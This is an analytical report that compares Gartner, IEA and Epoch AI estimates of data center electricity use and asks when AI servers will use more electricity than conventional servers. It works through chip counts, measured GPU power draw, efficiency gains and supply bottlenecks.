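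Suppliers have made the shortage of conventional servers worse by favoring more expensive AI products. For this reason, TrendForce's *Server Growth Slows on Component Delays; 2026 Shipments to Rise 13% YoY* (2026) cut its forecast for 2026 growth in total server shipments from nearly 20% to 13%, and judged that the lower figure would not fully reflect demand.

However, a shortage reduces electricity use less than it reduces sales. An operator who cannot get a replacement may keep an old server running, so retirements fall along with additions. If a shortage delays equal numbers of additions and retirements, it does not change the number of servers in use. The delay may even increase electricity use, because old servers do less work per kilowatt-hour.

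### AI agents and the demand for CPUs

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it, reading the result and trying again. The model runs on accelerators, while much of the other work, such as test runs, database queries and web searches, runs on CPUs, often in conventional servers. As people give agents more work, demand for both kinds of chip grows.

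The trackers began to report this effect in 2026. DIGITIMES's *Global server market, 1Q 2026* attributes a "general-purpose server revival" to agent tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenClaw, and says cloud companies shifted their purchases toward general-purpose machines. According to Hsiao, large US cloud providers bought 11.6% more servers in the second quarter than in the first and moved from AI servers toward CPU-centered ones. TrendForce had predicted in January that Google and Microsoft would buy more general-purpose servers to run trained AI models for users, which is called inference.

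By October, IDC was raising its forecast for servers without accelerators because of AI agents and inference. Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* (2026) forecasts that the same workloads and storage will support demand for general-purpose servers over its five-year forecast period.

Estimates of the growth in general-purpose server shipments vary. Lee's *AI demand spillover lifts 2026 general-purpose server shipments 10%* bases its 10% figure on supply chain sources. TrendForce's forecasts imply almost the same growth. It expects total shipments to grow by 12.8% and AI servers to grow by 28% and make up 17% of the 2026 total, which means other servers must grow by about 10%. DIGITIMES was more optimistic, predicting that purchases of CPU servers for AI agents would raise total shipments by 19.2%, to nearly 20 million. IDC's figure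 of 17% growth in units without accelerators covers only one quarter.

Revenue figures overstate the revival because prices are also rising. S&P Global (2026) gives a forecast of 43% growth in 2026 for general-purpose server revenue at Quanta, a large Taiwanese manufacturer. If Quanta's prices for these servers rose as fast as IDC's average, its shipments would grow by only about 7%. Some buyers are also ordering early. Stolarski and colleagues think the recent pattern of orders is consistent with customers building up inventory before expected shortages. Servers in a warehouse use no electricity, and an early order may only bring forward a purchase from 2027.

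Even so, Gartner's growth rates for conventional servers look low. If servers last five years and past sales were steady, each year's purchases equal 20% of the stock. When purchases rise by 10%, operators add 22% and retire 20%, so the stock grows by 2%. If the new servers draw as much power as the ones they replace, total power also rises by 2%, which fits Gartner's forecast. If they draw 25% more, total power rises by 7.5%. With purchases up by 17%, as in IDC's latest quarter, total power rises by about 3% in the first case and 9% in the second. Electricity use can stay as flat as Gartner expects while shipments grow this fast only if new conventional servers draw hardly any more power than old ones, or if operators retire old ones sooner.

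Growth might also pick up just as the period covered by Gartner's table ends. TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* forecasts that chip supply constraints will ease in 2027 and that demand for general-purpose servers will rebound. Gartner's forecast seems to date from the first quarter of 2026, before most of the evidence on agents appeared, so its next edition may well have a higher figure for conventional servers.

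A higher forecast for conventional servers would probably not change the year in which AI servers overtake them in electricity use. The IEA's model has conventional servers' use growing by about 9% a year. Applied to Gartner's 193 TWh for 2025, that rate gives 229 TWh in 2027, still below the 258 TWh that Gartner forecasts for AI-optimized servers. Conventional use would have to grow by nearly 16% a year to reach 258 TWh. But the higher forecast would leave less room for error in the AI figures. AI servers' use would have to grow by about 55% a year from 2025 to overtake conventional use in 2027, compared with 45% on Gartner's conventional figures. Total data center use in 2027 would also be 29 TWh higher than Gartner expects, before any extra cooling.

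### CPUs in AI racks and AI work on ordinary servers

The GB300 NVL72 also contains 36 NVIDIA CPUs based on designs from the British company Arm. Shilov (2026), in *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*, links Arm's rising share of the server market to GPU clusters and other high-end AI systems. Rising CPU sales are therefore weak evidence of growth in conventional servers unless the figures exclude CPUs that go into AI racks. Some Arm chips still go into general-purpose machines. TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) notes "meaningful incremental demand" from the Arm CPUs that Amazon and Google design for their own use.

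IDC classifies each server as a whole, by the hardware the manufacturer installed. A server sold with a GPU counts as a GPU server, including its CPUs, memory and fans. If the buyer adds the GPU later, IDC counts the server as non-accelerated. Gartner probably also assigns each server to one category.

Counting the CPUs in AI servers as conventional hardware would narrow the gap. If the two CPUs in a DGX B300 drew 350 watts each, they would account for about 5% of its 14.5 kW. Moving 5% of AI servers' electricity to the conventional total would still leave AI servers using more in 2027, at 245 TWh compared with 213 TWh. If conventional use also grew by 9% a year, the totals would be 245 and 242 TWh, too close to tell which would be larger.

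Classifying servers by the work they do would have the opposite effect. A CPU server that runs code for AI agents all day is a conventional server in IDC's figures and probably in Gartner's, although it would not be running that code without AI. In Gartner's 2026 forecast, conventional servers use only 20 TWh more than AI servers, so reclassifying a little over 10 TWh, or just over 5% of conventional servers' electricity, would put AI ahead. If agents and other AI services account for at least that much of conventional servers' use, AI computing already uses more electricity than all other server computing in 2026, a year before Gartner's crossover.

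## Chip counts and measured power draw

Estimates of AI servers' electricity use based on chip counts are close to Gartner's for both 2025 and 2026, but uncertainty about average power draw alone can change the chip-based estimates by tens of terawatt-hours.

### From chips to terawatt-hours

The calculation multiplies six quantities:

Electricity in a year = chips in service × rated power per chip × server factor × average use × PUE × hours in a year

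The server factor adds the power used by the CPUs, memory, fans and network cards that share a server with the accelerators. NVIDIA's eight-GPU H100 server, its leading design in 2023 and 2024, has a rated power of 10.2 kW. The eight GPUs account for 5.6 kW of this, at 700 watts each, so the server factor is 1.82. Average use is the server's average draw divided by its rated power. Leaving out PUE gives a figure for the servers alone, which is comparable with Gartner's.

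Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes the most detailed public count of AI chips. It estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, including cooling and all other equipment. Epoch gets this figure by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5, so the chips themselves account for about 12 GW. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the number shipped at roughly 20 million, which works out to about 600 watts per chip. A current chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, but many of the 20 million are older and less powerful.

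The 12 GW is a year-end figure, and far fewer chips were running in January 2025 than in December. In an analysis of who owns these chips, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Rated power grew less, because newer chips do more computing per watt. According to the same analysis, OpenAI tripled its data center power that year and roughly quadrupled its computing power, so its computing per watt rose by about a third. If computing per watt rose as much worldwide, the chips' rated power grew 2.25-fold, from 5.3 GW to 12 GW.

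Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With the same efficiency gain, the rated power of new chips grows by nearly 90% a year. Manufacturers added 6.7 GW in 2025, so at that rate they would add about 12.5 GW in 2026.

The table assumes steady growth within each year, a server factor of 1.79, average use of 65% and a PUE of 1.2. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, used the last three values in *Artificial intelligence: Supply chain constraints and energy implications* (2025).

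| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of chips, start of year (GW) | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| Rated power of chips, end of year (GW) | 12.0 | 24.5 |
| Average over the year (GW) | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| Including the rest of the server (GW) | 15.5 | 32.7 |
| Average draw at 65% of rated power (GW) | 10.1 | 21.2 |
| Electricity used by AI servers (TWh) | 88 | 186 |
| The same with overhead (TWh) | 106 | 223 |
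| Gartner, AI-optimized servers only (TWh) | 95 | 175 |

For servers alone, the chip count gives a figure 7% lower than Gartner's for 2025 and 6% higher for 2026. Gartner publishes no figure for AI servers that includes their overhead. Applying a PUE of 1.2 to its server figures gives 114 TWh for 2025 and 210 TWh for 2026, compared with 106 TWh and 223 TWh from the chip count. Allocating Gartner's "cooling and other infrastructure" electricity in proportion to server use would raise the AI server totals to 147 TWh and 267 TWh, but this probably overstates their overhead.

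Multiplying Epoch's 30 GW by the hours in a year gives 263 TWh, nearly three times Gartner's figure for 2025. Using the average stock of chips instead of the year-end stock reduces this to 190 TWh. Allowing for average use of 65% lowers it to 123 TWh, and counting only the servers leaves 88 TWh.

The data are too uncertain to support a match as close as 7%. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. If the total chip count were equally uncertain, AI servers could have used anywhere from 59 to 132 TWh of electricity in 2025. The true range is probably narrower, since errors for different manufacturers should partly cancel out.

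### What the published estimates count

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Epoch estimates sales for the five chip designers it covers: NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For NVIDIA and AMD, Epoch divides AI chip revenue by average prices. Google does not disclose how many of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) it buys, so Epoch estimates Google's spending from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and divides by an estimated price.

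The estimate for Amazon is 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips in use, based on two campuses that hold about 1.3 million, judged to be about half of the total. The estimate for Huawei combines those of outside analysts into a total of about 800,000 chips for 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, though it may cover only chips made entirely within China.

De Vries-Gao estimated chip counts from a production bottleneck instead of from sales. The bottleneck is CoWoS, a process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses to join processors and memory into a single package. Nearly all leading accelerators need it. Analysts estimated that TSMC could process 327,400 wafers this way in 2024 and that NVIDIA used 48% of them. Most of NVIDIA's share went to its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. At 29 chips per wafer, NVIDIA could have made about 3.3 million Hopper chips that year.

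Similar calculations for the other NVIDIA and AMD chips made in 2023 and 2024 gave a combined rated power of 3.8 GW. The two companies used 57% of the packaging capacity, so de Vries-Gao scaled the figure up to 6.7 GW to include other companies' chips. Adding 79% for the rest of each server raised the total to 12 GW. With average use of 65% and a PUE of 1.2, the hardware would draw 9.4 GW, or 82 TWh over a year. Counting only NVIDIA and AMD gives 46 TWh.

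The 2025 range of 46 to 82 TWh, or 38 to 68 TWh without overhead, leaves out every chip made that year, so it does not conflict with Gartner's 95 TWh. De Vries-Gao also projected that AI systems would draw 23 GW by the end of 2025 if TSMC doubled its packaging capacity again, as it planned to. The average of 9.4 and 23 GW is 16.2 GW, which works out at 118 TWh for the servers alone, about a quarter more than Gartner's figure.

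*The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (De Vries-Gao, 2025) uses 9.4 GW and 23 GW as the lower and upper limits for the whole of 2025. The upper limit amounts to 201 TWh, but it treats hardware that existed only at the end of the year as if it had run since January. The paper explains that analysts resort to counting chips because none of the 11 large technology companies it examined reported how much electricity its AI work used.

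Both counts include chips that are not yet running, because Epoch counts delivered chips and operators need time to install them and switch them on. If that takes three months, the worked estimate falls from 88 to 72 TWh for 2025 and from 186 to 156 TWh for 2026. Longer waits for power or buildings would lower these estimates further. Epoch also does not subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference because so many of the chips are new.

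Custom chips are a bigger problem for de Vries-Gao's estimate than for Epoch's. De Vries-Gao scales up from NVIDIA and AMD, which assumes that a wafer of Google's TPUs has as much rated power as a wafer of NVIDIA's or AMD's GPUs. Google has not published the data needed to check this. The assumption may explain why de Vries-Gao estimates 6.7 GW of chips at the end of 2024, compared with 5.3 GW in the estimate above. Epoch estimates TPUs separately but leaves out smaller manufacturers, such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel.

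TPUs also matter more for 2026 than for earlier years. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters, to roughly 800,000 chips.

De Vries-Gao's method also misses Chinese chips that TSMC does not package. Epoch AI includes Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, but not China's smaller designers. Epoch estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Smuggling changes where these chips use electricity but not the world total, because their manufacturers recorded the sales and the chips are already in the count.

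Each generation of chips also needs more power than the last. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) takes the rated power of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, subtracts the share used by their internal network switches, and divides the rest by the number of GPUs. The result is 1,454 watts per GPU for the GB200 rack, 1,663 watts for the GB300 and 2,631 watts for the first Rubin rack. NVIDIA has not published a rated power for the Rubin rack, so that figure is based on outside estimates. If it is right, each Rubin GPU will need about 80% more power than a GB200 GPU.

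### What AI servers draw in use

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of an eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory for *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*. They trained the image classifier ResNet-152 twice, with batches of 512 and then 4,096 images. They then trained the 13-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 to answer questions about images. For comparison, they ran a stress test that loaded the GPUs, CPUs and memory as heavily as possible.

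The server is rated at 10.2 kW but never drew more than 8.5 kW, even in the stress test. Its median draw was 7.9 kW while training the language model and 1.86 kW when idle.

The table lists these results beside measurements of individual GPUs. The server and GPU percentages are not directly comparable, because a server's rated power also covers its fans, CPUs and memory, which rarely all reach their maximum at the same time.

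| Hardware | Workload | Draw as a share of rated power |
|---|---|---|
| H100 server, eight GPUs | Idle | 18% |
| H100 server, eight GPUs | Training an image classifier, small batches | 46% |
| H100 server, eight GPUs | Training an image classifier, large batches | 61% |
| H100 server, eight GPUs | Training a language model | 78% |
| H100 server, eight GPUs | Stress test | 83% |
| Single H100 GPU | Idle | 10% |
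| Single H100 GPU | Language model inference, 1 request | 44% |
| Single H100 GPU | Language model inference, 64 requests at once | 80% |
| Single B300 GPU | Convolutional image models | 36–53% |
| Single B200 or B300 GPU | ViT-Large, another image model | 95–97% |

One server in one laboratory may not be typical, and companies train large models on thousands of servers at once. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the Brookhaven data with measurements that the cloud company Sustainable Metal Cloud submitted to an industry benchmark, including some from training runs across several servers. Even demanding jobs averaged no more than 76% of rated power, and estimates that assumed full rated power were wrong by 27 to 37%.

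The two inference figures come from a curve in *The 1/W Law* (2026), which is based on measurements by Liang and colleagues. An H100's power draw rises from 43% of its rated power to 86% as it handles more simultaneous requests. Serving 64 requests at once takes less than twice the power of serving one, so a busy chip uses much less electricity per request.

The paper calls the lower end of this curve, about 300 watts, idle power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that idle H100s in the Kestrel supercomputer drew 72.5 watts each. The inference chips probably drew more power because they had a model loaded and ready to answer, while the Kestrel chips were running nothing. If so, companies that keep models ready at all hours save less electricity in quiet periods than the Kestrel figure suggests.

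Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, tested eight-GPU clusters of NVIDIA's newer B200 and B300 chips. The 1,100-watt B300 drew about half its full power or less on some image models and nearly all of it on another, so a chip's draw depends heavily on the software it runs. The tests kept all the data in the GPUs' memory. In ordinary use, chips sometimes wait for data, which lowers their average draw.

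A server's average power draw over a year also includes the hours when it has little to do. If a server trains language models 80% of the time, at 78% of rated power, and sits idle for the rest, it averages 66% of rated power. If it is busy only half the time, it averages 48%. The first average is close to the 65% in the worked estimate.

De Vries-Gao derived the 65% differently, from a report that data center GPUs are typically 60 to 70% utilized. Utilization measures how busy a chip is, not how much of its rated power it draws. In tests by Latif and colleagues, the server drew 46% of its rated power at 36% GPU utilization and 61% at 77% utilization. Interpolating linearly between those points gives about 57% of rated power at 65% utilization. Using 57% would lower the worked estimate to 77 TWh for 2025 and 163 TWh for 2026.

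### From 50% to 80% of rated power

Based on measured draw and plausible idle time, AI servers as a whole average between about 50 and 80% of their rated power. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) gives 60 to 80% as the typical range for GPUs. The next table repeats the worked estimate at three levels of average draw, with everything else unchanged.

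| Average use | 2025, servers (TWh) | 2025, with overhead (TWh) | 2026, servers (TWh) | 2026, with overhead (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68 | 82 | 143 | 172 |
| 65% | 88 | 106 | 186 | 223 |
| 80% | 109 | 130 | 229 | 275 |

Increasing the assumed average use from 50% to 80% raises every figure by 60%. The estimate would match Gartner's exactly if average use were 70% in 2025 and 61% in 2026, both of which are plausible. The lower figure for 2026 could mean that Gartner expects more chips to be waiting for installation in 2026, or that Epoch's trend overstates sales that year.

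Electricity use rises less than proportionally with GPU utilization, because idle chips draw power too. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) calculates that developing Moshi, an AI speech model, took 3.81 GWh at 50% utilization or 4.76 GWh at 80%, assuming a PUE of 1.25. That is 25% more electricity for a 60% increase in utilization.

The crossover year also depends on AI servers' average power draw. If they averaged 68% of rated power in 2026, they would use 195 TWh, the same as Gartner's figure for conventional servers. The crossover could therefore already be happening in 2026 even if the chip count is correct.

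It is harder to find plausible assumptions that delay the crossover beyond 2027. If manufacturers add 12.5 GW of chips in 2027, the same as in 2026, and average use is only 50%, AI servers will use 241 TWh that year. A three-month delay in switching chips on would reduce this to 217 TWh, still more than the 200 TWh that Gartner forecasts for conventional servers. AI servers could still use less than conventional servers in 2027 if 2026 chip sales are well below Epoch's trend, or if operators cannot get enough power to run the chips they have bought.

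### Falling energy per task

A common objection to forecasts like Gartner's is that AI is quickly becoming more efficient. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth and colleagues, 2025), Google's researchers report that the energy used by the median text prompt to the company's Gemini apps fell 33-fold in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), including idle machines and data center overhead.

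*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a higher estimate of about 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Even at that rate, replying to ten such messages a day from each of a billion people would use only about 2.2 TWh a year. That is a little over 1% of what Gartner expects AI servers to use in 2026, so simple chat cannot explain most of AI's electricity use.

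Training, research and heavier tasks account for some of the rest. The IEA says that generating video, reasoning through a problem at length or working as an agent can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. A task that needs a thousand times Google's 0.24 Wh uses 240 Wh. A hundred million of those a day would use nearly 9 TWh a year, about four times as much as the ten billion chat messages.

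Growth in AI use has also offset much of the efficiency gain. The IEA reports that the number of active users tripled in a year and that electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold and each user had done the same amount of work, electricity for answering requests would have fallen by 70%. Electricity per user only halved, so work per user must have grown about fivefold. This estimate is rough because the electricity figure also includes training.

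While chips are scarce, better software mostly increases the work each one does. Suppose a company has 1,000 GPUs running day and night and more requests than they can handle. An improvement that makes each request ten times faster lets the same GPUs answer ten times as many. Energy per request falls by 90%, but the GPUs still run all day and draw about as much power as before. Total electricity use falls only if the company runs out of useful work for them.

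AI companies still want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, it estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of the chips had grown 2.6-fold. Companies got more agent work out of each unit of computing power but kept buying chips.

More efficient hardware has not reduced total power draw. Leading chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year, but computing per dollar has improved at roughly the same rate. Epoch AI points out that each dollar spent on AI chips therefore adds about as many watts of demand as it did before. As long as that holds, growth in AI's electricity use depends mainly on how much companies spend on chips.

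The efficiency objection would be much stronger if demand for AI work stopped keeping up. Servers would then spend more time idle, and the Brookhaven server drew less than a quarter as much power when idle as when training a language model. Electricity use would start to fall before operators retired any machines, and they would probably buy fewer new ones. Such a glut looks unlikely before the crossover Gartner forecasts, because the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to continue until at least the end of 2027.

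## The IEA's model of installed equipment

The IEA models all the equipment in the world's data centers, so its results can be used to check both Gartner's totals and Gartner's figures for AI servers. The two organizations nearly agree on how much electricity AI used in 2025, but they disagree about how fast that use is growing. At the IEA's growth rates, AI servers would begin using more electricity than conventional servers around 2029, two years later than Gartner forecasts.

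### From server shipments to electricity

The model starts with server shipments, because servers use most of a data center's electricity. The IEA (2026) gets data on past shipments and projections for the next five years from the technology industry, chiefly from the research firm Omdia. It then works out how many servers are in use each year, estimates the power they draw, and adds the power used by storage, networking and overhead.

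In the Base Case, the IEA's central projection, manufacturers ship around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030. If those servers drew 65% of their capacity on average, they would use 114 TWh a year, or 137 TWh with another 20% for overhead. But part of each shipment replaces old machines. If operators retired servers after five years, the 2030 shipment would have to replace the servers delivered in 2025, about 12 GW based on Epoch AI's chip count. The remaining 8 GW would raise electricity use by about 55 TWh, including overhead. Assumptions about retirement therefore affect a forecast for 2030 much more than one for 2027, when most AI servers will still be new.

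The results depend heavily on the industry's projections. In the Base Case, accelerator shipments in 2030 are 2.2 times those of 2025, or about 17% growth a year. If shipments grew by 28% in 2026, about the rate TrendForce forecasts for AI servers, they could then grow by only 14 or 15% a year through 2030 without exceeding the IEA's figure. However, the power of the servers shipped can rise faster than the number of chips.

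Gartner probably starts from similar market research, so the two forecasts are not fully independent. But the IEA is more open about its reasoning. Spencer and Singh name the outside experts who commented on drafts of the April report, including Kamiya, Coroamă, and employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA.

### The four cases

The IEA projects data center electricity use in four cases. The figures for 2035 come from its 2025 edition.

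| Case | Main assumptions | Electricity use in 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and supply bottlenecks | about 1,200 |
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, with bottlenecks easing over time | more than 1,700 |
| High Efficiency | The same demand for services as in the Base Case, but more efficient software and hardware | about 970 |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, weaker investment and local delays | about 700 |

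The Base Case figure is the least exact. Khattak's *Power consumed by data centres could reach 1,200 TWh by 2035* gives up to 1,200 TWh, while the IEA puts Lift-Off around 45% above the Base Case, which implies a Base Case of about 1,170 TWh.

In its main forecast, Gartner expects data centers to use over 1,200 TWh in 2030, a level the IEA's Base Case reaches in 2035. That is about the same as the 2030 figure in Lift-Off, the IEA's highest case. In the 2025 edition, electricity use in Lift-Off triples from 415 TWh in 2024 to roughly 1,245 TWh in 2030.

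In the Headwinds Case, electricity use levels off after 2030 at around 700 TWh, 44% above the IEA's figure for 2025, because efficiency gains offset most of the growth in computing. Total use would not double even by 2035, although companies would be doing much more computing than today.

### The updates of April and November 2026

In April 2026 the IEA estimated that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and projected 950 TWh for 2030, compared with 945 TWh in its projection a year earlier. The IEA acknowledged that booming investment and the growing number of planned projects seemed to justify a higher figure, but judged that financial and physical limits would slow growth in the next few years. For the same reason, it now places the Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case in the near term. It also expects the two lower cases to diverge from the Base Case somewhat later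 than before, because investment is strong and people are adopting energy-intensive uses such as AI agents.

The April update also separates AI-focused data centers from conventional ones. Electricity use at AI-focused facilities rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to more than triple by 2030, to around 465 TWh. Conventional facilities would use the other 485 TWh. *Powering the Digital Economy*, a set of IEA slides from June (Kauf, 2026), shows conventional facilities' use growing by 40% between 2025 and 2030.

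These rounded figures give a range for the electricity that AI-focused facilities used in 2025. If their use more than triples to reach 465 TWh, it was below 155 TWh in 2025. If conventional facilities grow by exactly 40% to reach 485 TWh, they used 346 TWh in 2025, which leaves 139 TWh of that year's total for the AI-focused ones. AI-focused facilities therefore probably used between 139 and 155 TWh, or about 30% of all data center electricity.

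The IEA published its *World Energy Outlook* on November 19. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a projection of roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030 in the Stated Policies Scenario, which reflects policies that governments have in place or have announced. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) gives the same figure and describes it as double the current level. The projection is about 5% higher than April's, though rounding may account for some of the difference, and remains well below Gartner's 1,200 TWh.

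The November report may have raised AI's share of the growth. According to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the *Outlook*, about three-quarters of the expected growth will go to data centers for AI. In the April figures, AI-focused facilities account for 67 to 70% of the growth in electricity use. If they accounted for three-quarters of the growth to 1,000 TWh, they would use 525 to 541 TWh in 2030, more than conventional facilities. However, the article gives the three-quarters figure right after its investment figures, so it may be a share of investment rather than of electricity use.

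The IEA also uses satellite images to track construction at 93 large AI data centers. 金融界 reports that their capacity grew about tenfold in two years. In April, the IEA had said that the capacity of such sites more than tripled in 18 months. These growth rates are a poor guide to AI computing as a whole, because very few such sites existed two years ago. The size of the projects is more informative, with fewer than 100 of them needing 50 GW in total. If they drew 48% of that on average, the ratio for all data centers in 2025, they would use about 210 TWh a year. This is around two-thirds of the increase that the IEA expects at AI-focused facilities by 2030, though some of the sites are already partly running.

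### Total electricity use in the two forecasts

The IEA's forecast starts higher than Gartner's and ends lower. The table shows both forecasts in terawatt-hours. The IEA's figures for 2026 and 2027 are interpolations that assume steady growth to 2030.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, June 2026 | 447 | 565 | 702 | over 1,200 | 21.8% |
| IEA, April 2026 | 485 | 555 | 635 | 950 | 14.4% |
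| IEA, November 2026 | 485 | 561 | 648 | about 1,000 | 15.6% |

Gartner and the IEA give similar estimates of the growth in data centers' electricity use in 2025, at 15.5% and 17% respectively. Both rates are higher than the IEA's average of 12% a year for the five years to 2024. Gartner expects growth to speed up to 26% in 2026, while the IEA's projections for 2030 imply slightly slower growth after 2025.

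Electricity use roughly doubles by 2030 in both of the IEA's central projections, while Gartner expects it to grow 2.7-fold. Whether it "more than doubles" depends partly on the starting figure. The IEA's projection of 950 TWh is 1.96 times its own estimate for 2025 and 2.13 times Gartner's. The November projection is 2.06 times the IEA's 2025 figure.

### AI's share of the total

Gartner counts AI-optimized servers, while the IEA counts AI-focused facilities. To make their figures comparable, the next table adds a proportional share of "cooling and other infrastructure" to each of Gartner's two kinds of server. Gartner's 2030 figures are based on Linglan Wang's estimate that AI servers will use nearly half of the total that year, and assume that infrastructure keeps its 35% share. The IEA's 2027 figures again assume steady growth.

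| Electricity use (TWh) | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, AI servers with infrastructure | 147 | 395 | about 900 |
| IEA, AI-focused facilities | 139–155 | 225–241 | 465 |
| Gartner, conventional servers with infrastructure | 300 | 306 | about 300 |
| IEA, conventional facilities | 330–346 | 385–396 | 485 |

Gartner's 147 TWh for 2025 falls in the middle of the IEA's range, but it includes a proportional share of cooling, and new AI facilities need less than that. With a PUE of 1.2, Gartner's AI servers and their overhead would use only 114 TWh, which matches the IEA's range less well. The IEA's figure includes storage, network switches and some ordinary servers in AI-focused facilities, but excludes accelerated servers in ordinary data centers, which Gartner counts as AI. These differences partly cancel out, and each is smaller than the disagreement about 2027.

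By that year, Gartner's figure for AI is at least 64% higher than the IEA's. On the IEA's path, AI-focused facilities would not use 395 TWh until 2029 or 2030. The estimates already differed for 2025, when AI's electricity use rose by 78% in Gartner's figures, with infrastructure included, and by 50% in the IEA's.

The table also shows that the 2030 totals understate the disagreement. Gartner's total is 250 TWh higher than the IEA's April figure, with AI about 435 TWh higher and conventional computing about 185 TWh lower.

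### When each forecast has AI ahead

In the IEA's April figures, AI-focused facilities use 465 TWh in 2030 and conventional ones use 485 TWh, so AI-focused facilities would probably overtake conventional ones in 2031. That is later than Gartner's crossover, partly because the IEA compares whole facilities. It counts an accelerated server in an ordinary company data center, and the server's cooling, as conventional use.

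In its 2025 projection, the IEA expected electricity use to grow by 30% a year in accelerated servers and 9% a year in conventional ones between 2024 and 2030. Accelerated servers would account for almost half of the total increase of 530 TWh in data centres' electricity use, and conventional servers for around 20%.

These figures imply how much electricity each type of server used in 2024. Growth of 30% a year for six years multiplies accelerated servers' electricity use by 4.8. If "almost half" means 48%, they add about 254 TWh, so they start at about 66 TWh. Conventional servers grow 1.7-fold and add 106 TWh, so they start at about 157 TWh. At steady growth rates, accelerated servers overtake conventional ones in 2029, using about 247 TWh against 242 TWh. The IEA gives only approximate shares, so the crossover in its model could come a year earlier or later.

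| What is compared | Gartner | IEA |
|---|---|---|
| Servers only | 2027 | around 2029 |
| Servers with infrastructure (Gartner) or whole facilities (IEA) | 2027 | around 2031, or perhaps 2030 on the November figures |

The two-year gap comes from different growth rates and has little to do with starting levels. If Gartner's 2025 figures, 95 TWh for AI servers and 193 TWh for conventional ones, grew at the IEA's rates, the two would be almost exactly equal in 2029. Counting facilities instead of servers adds another year or two to the gap.

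### Conventional servers

The IEA puts growth for conventional servers at 9% a year, compared with 1 to 2% in Gartner's forecast. The April update implies growth of 7 to 8% a year for conventional facilities as a whole. The 2026 rise in shipments of conventional servers fits the IEA's view better than Gartner's.

This difference can determine when AI servers overtake conventional ones if AI grows more slowly than Gartner expects. If AI servers' electricity use grew from Gartner's 95 TWh by 50% a year, the rate the IEA reports for AI-focused facilities in 2025, it would reach 214 TWh in 2027. That is more than the 200 TWh Gartner forecasts for conventional servers, but less than the 229 TWh they would use if their consumption grew by 9% a year.

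Gartner's total is higher than the IEA's entirely because of AI, so the difference depends on the number of AI servers that manufacturers can build and the number that operators can switch on. Faster growth in conventional computing raises the IEA's total and so narrows the gap.

### Memory and other bottlenecks

The IEA says that bottlenecks make faster near-term growth less likely. Kauf lists six: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging.

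Memory is the most direct limit on the number of AI servers. The leading GPU systems of 2023 had less than 150 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and those of 2027 will have more than 1,000. Producing a gigabyte of this memory takes three times as much factory capacity as producing a gigabyte of conventional memory, and a new chip factory needs about two years to start operating. The IEA cites analysts who estimate that current production can support at most around 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027.

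Gartner's forecast is within that limit. Gartner expects AI servers' electricity use to grow by 83 TWh in 2027, an average draw of 9.5 GW. Operators would need to add about 15 GW of servers if the new ones draw 65% of their rated power, or 19 GW if they draw 50%. The memory shortage is therefore not a reason to reject Gartner's figures for 2026 and 2027.

It might instead explain why Gartner expects the yearly increase to level off. On Epoch AI's trend, manufacturers will add about 12.5 GW of AI chips in 2026, or 22 GW including the rest of each server. With a ceiling of 25 GW, their 2027 additions could be only about 14% larger.

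The same chip count suggests that the Base Case is too low. The IEA expects shipments of around 20 GW a year by 2030, and Epoch AI's trend reaches that level in 2026. Definitions may explain part of the difference, because the IEA may count the most power a server draws in operation instead of its rated power. The H100 server that Latif and colleagues tested never drew more than 83% of its rating. Taking 83% of Epoch AI's 22 GW for 2026 gives about 18 GW, which is still nearly the rate the IEA expects in 2030.

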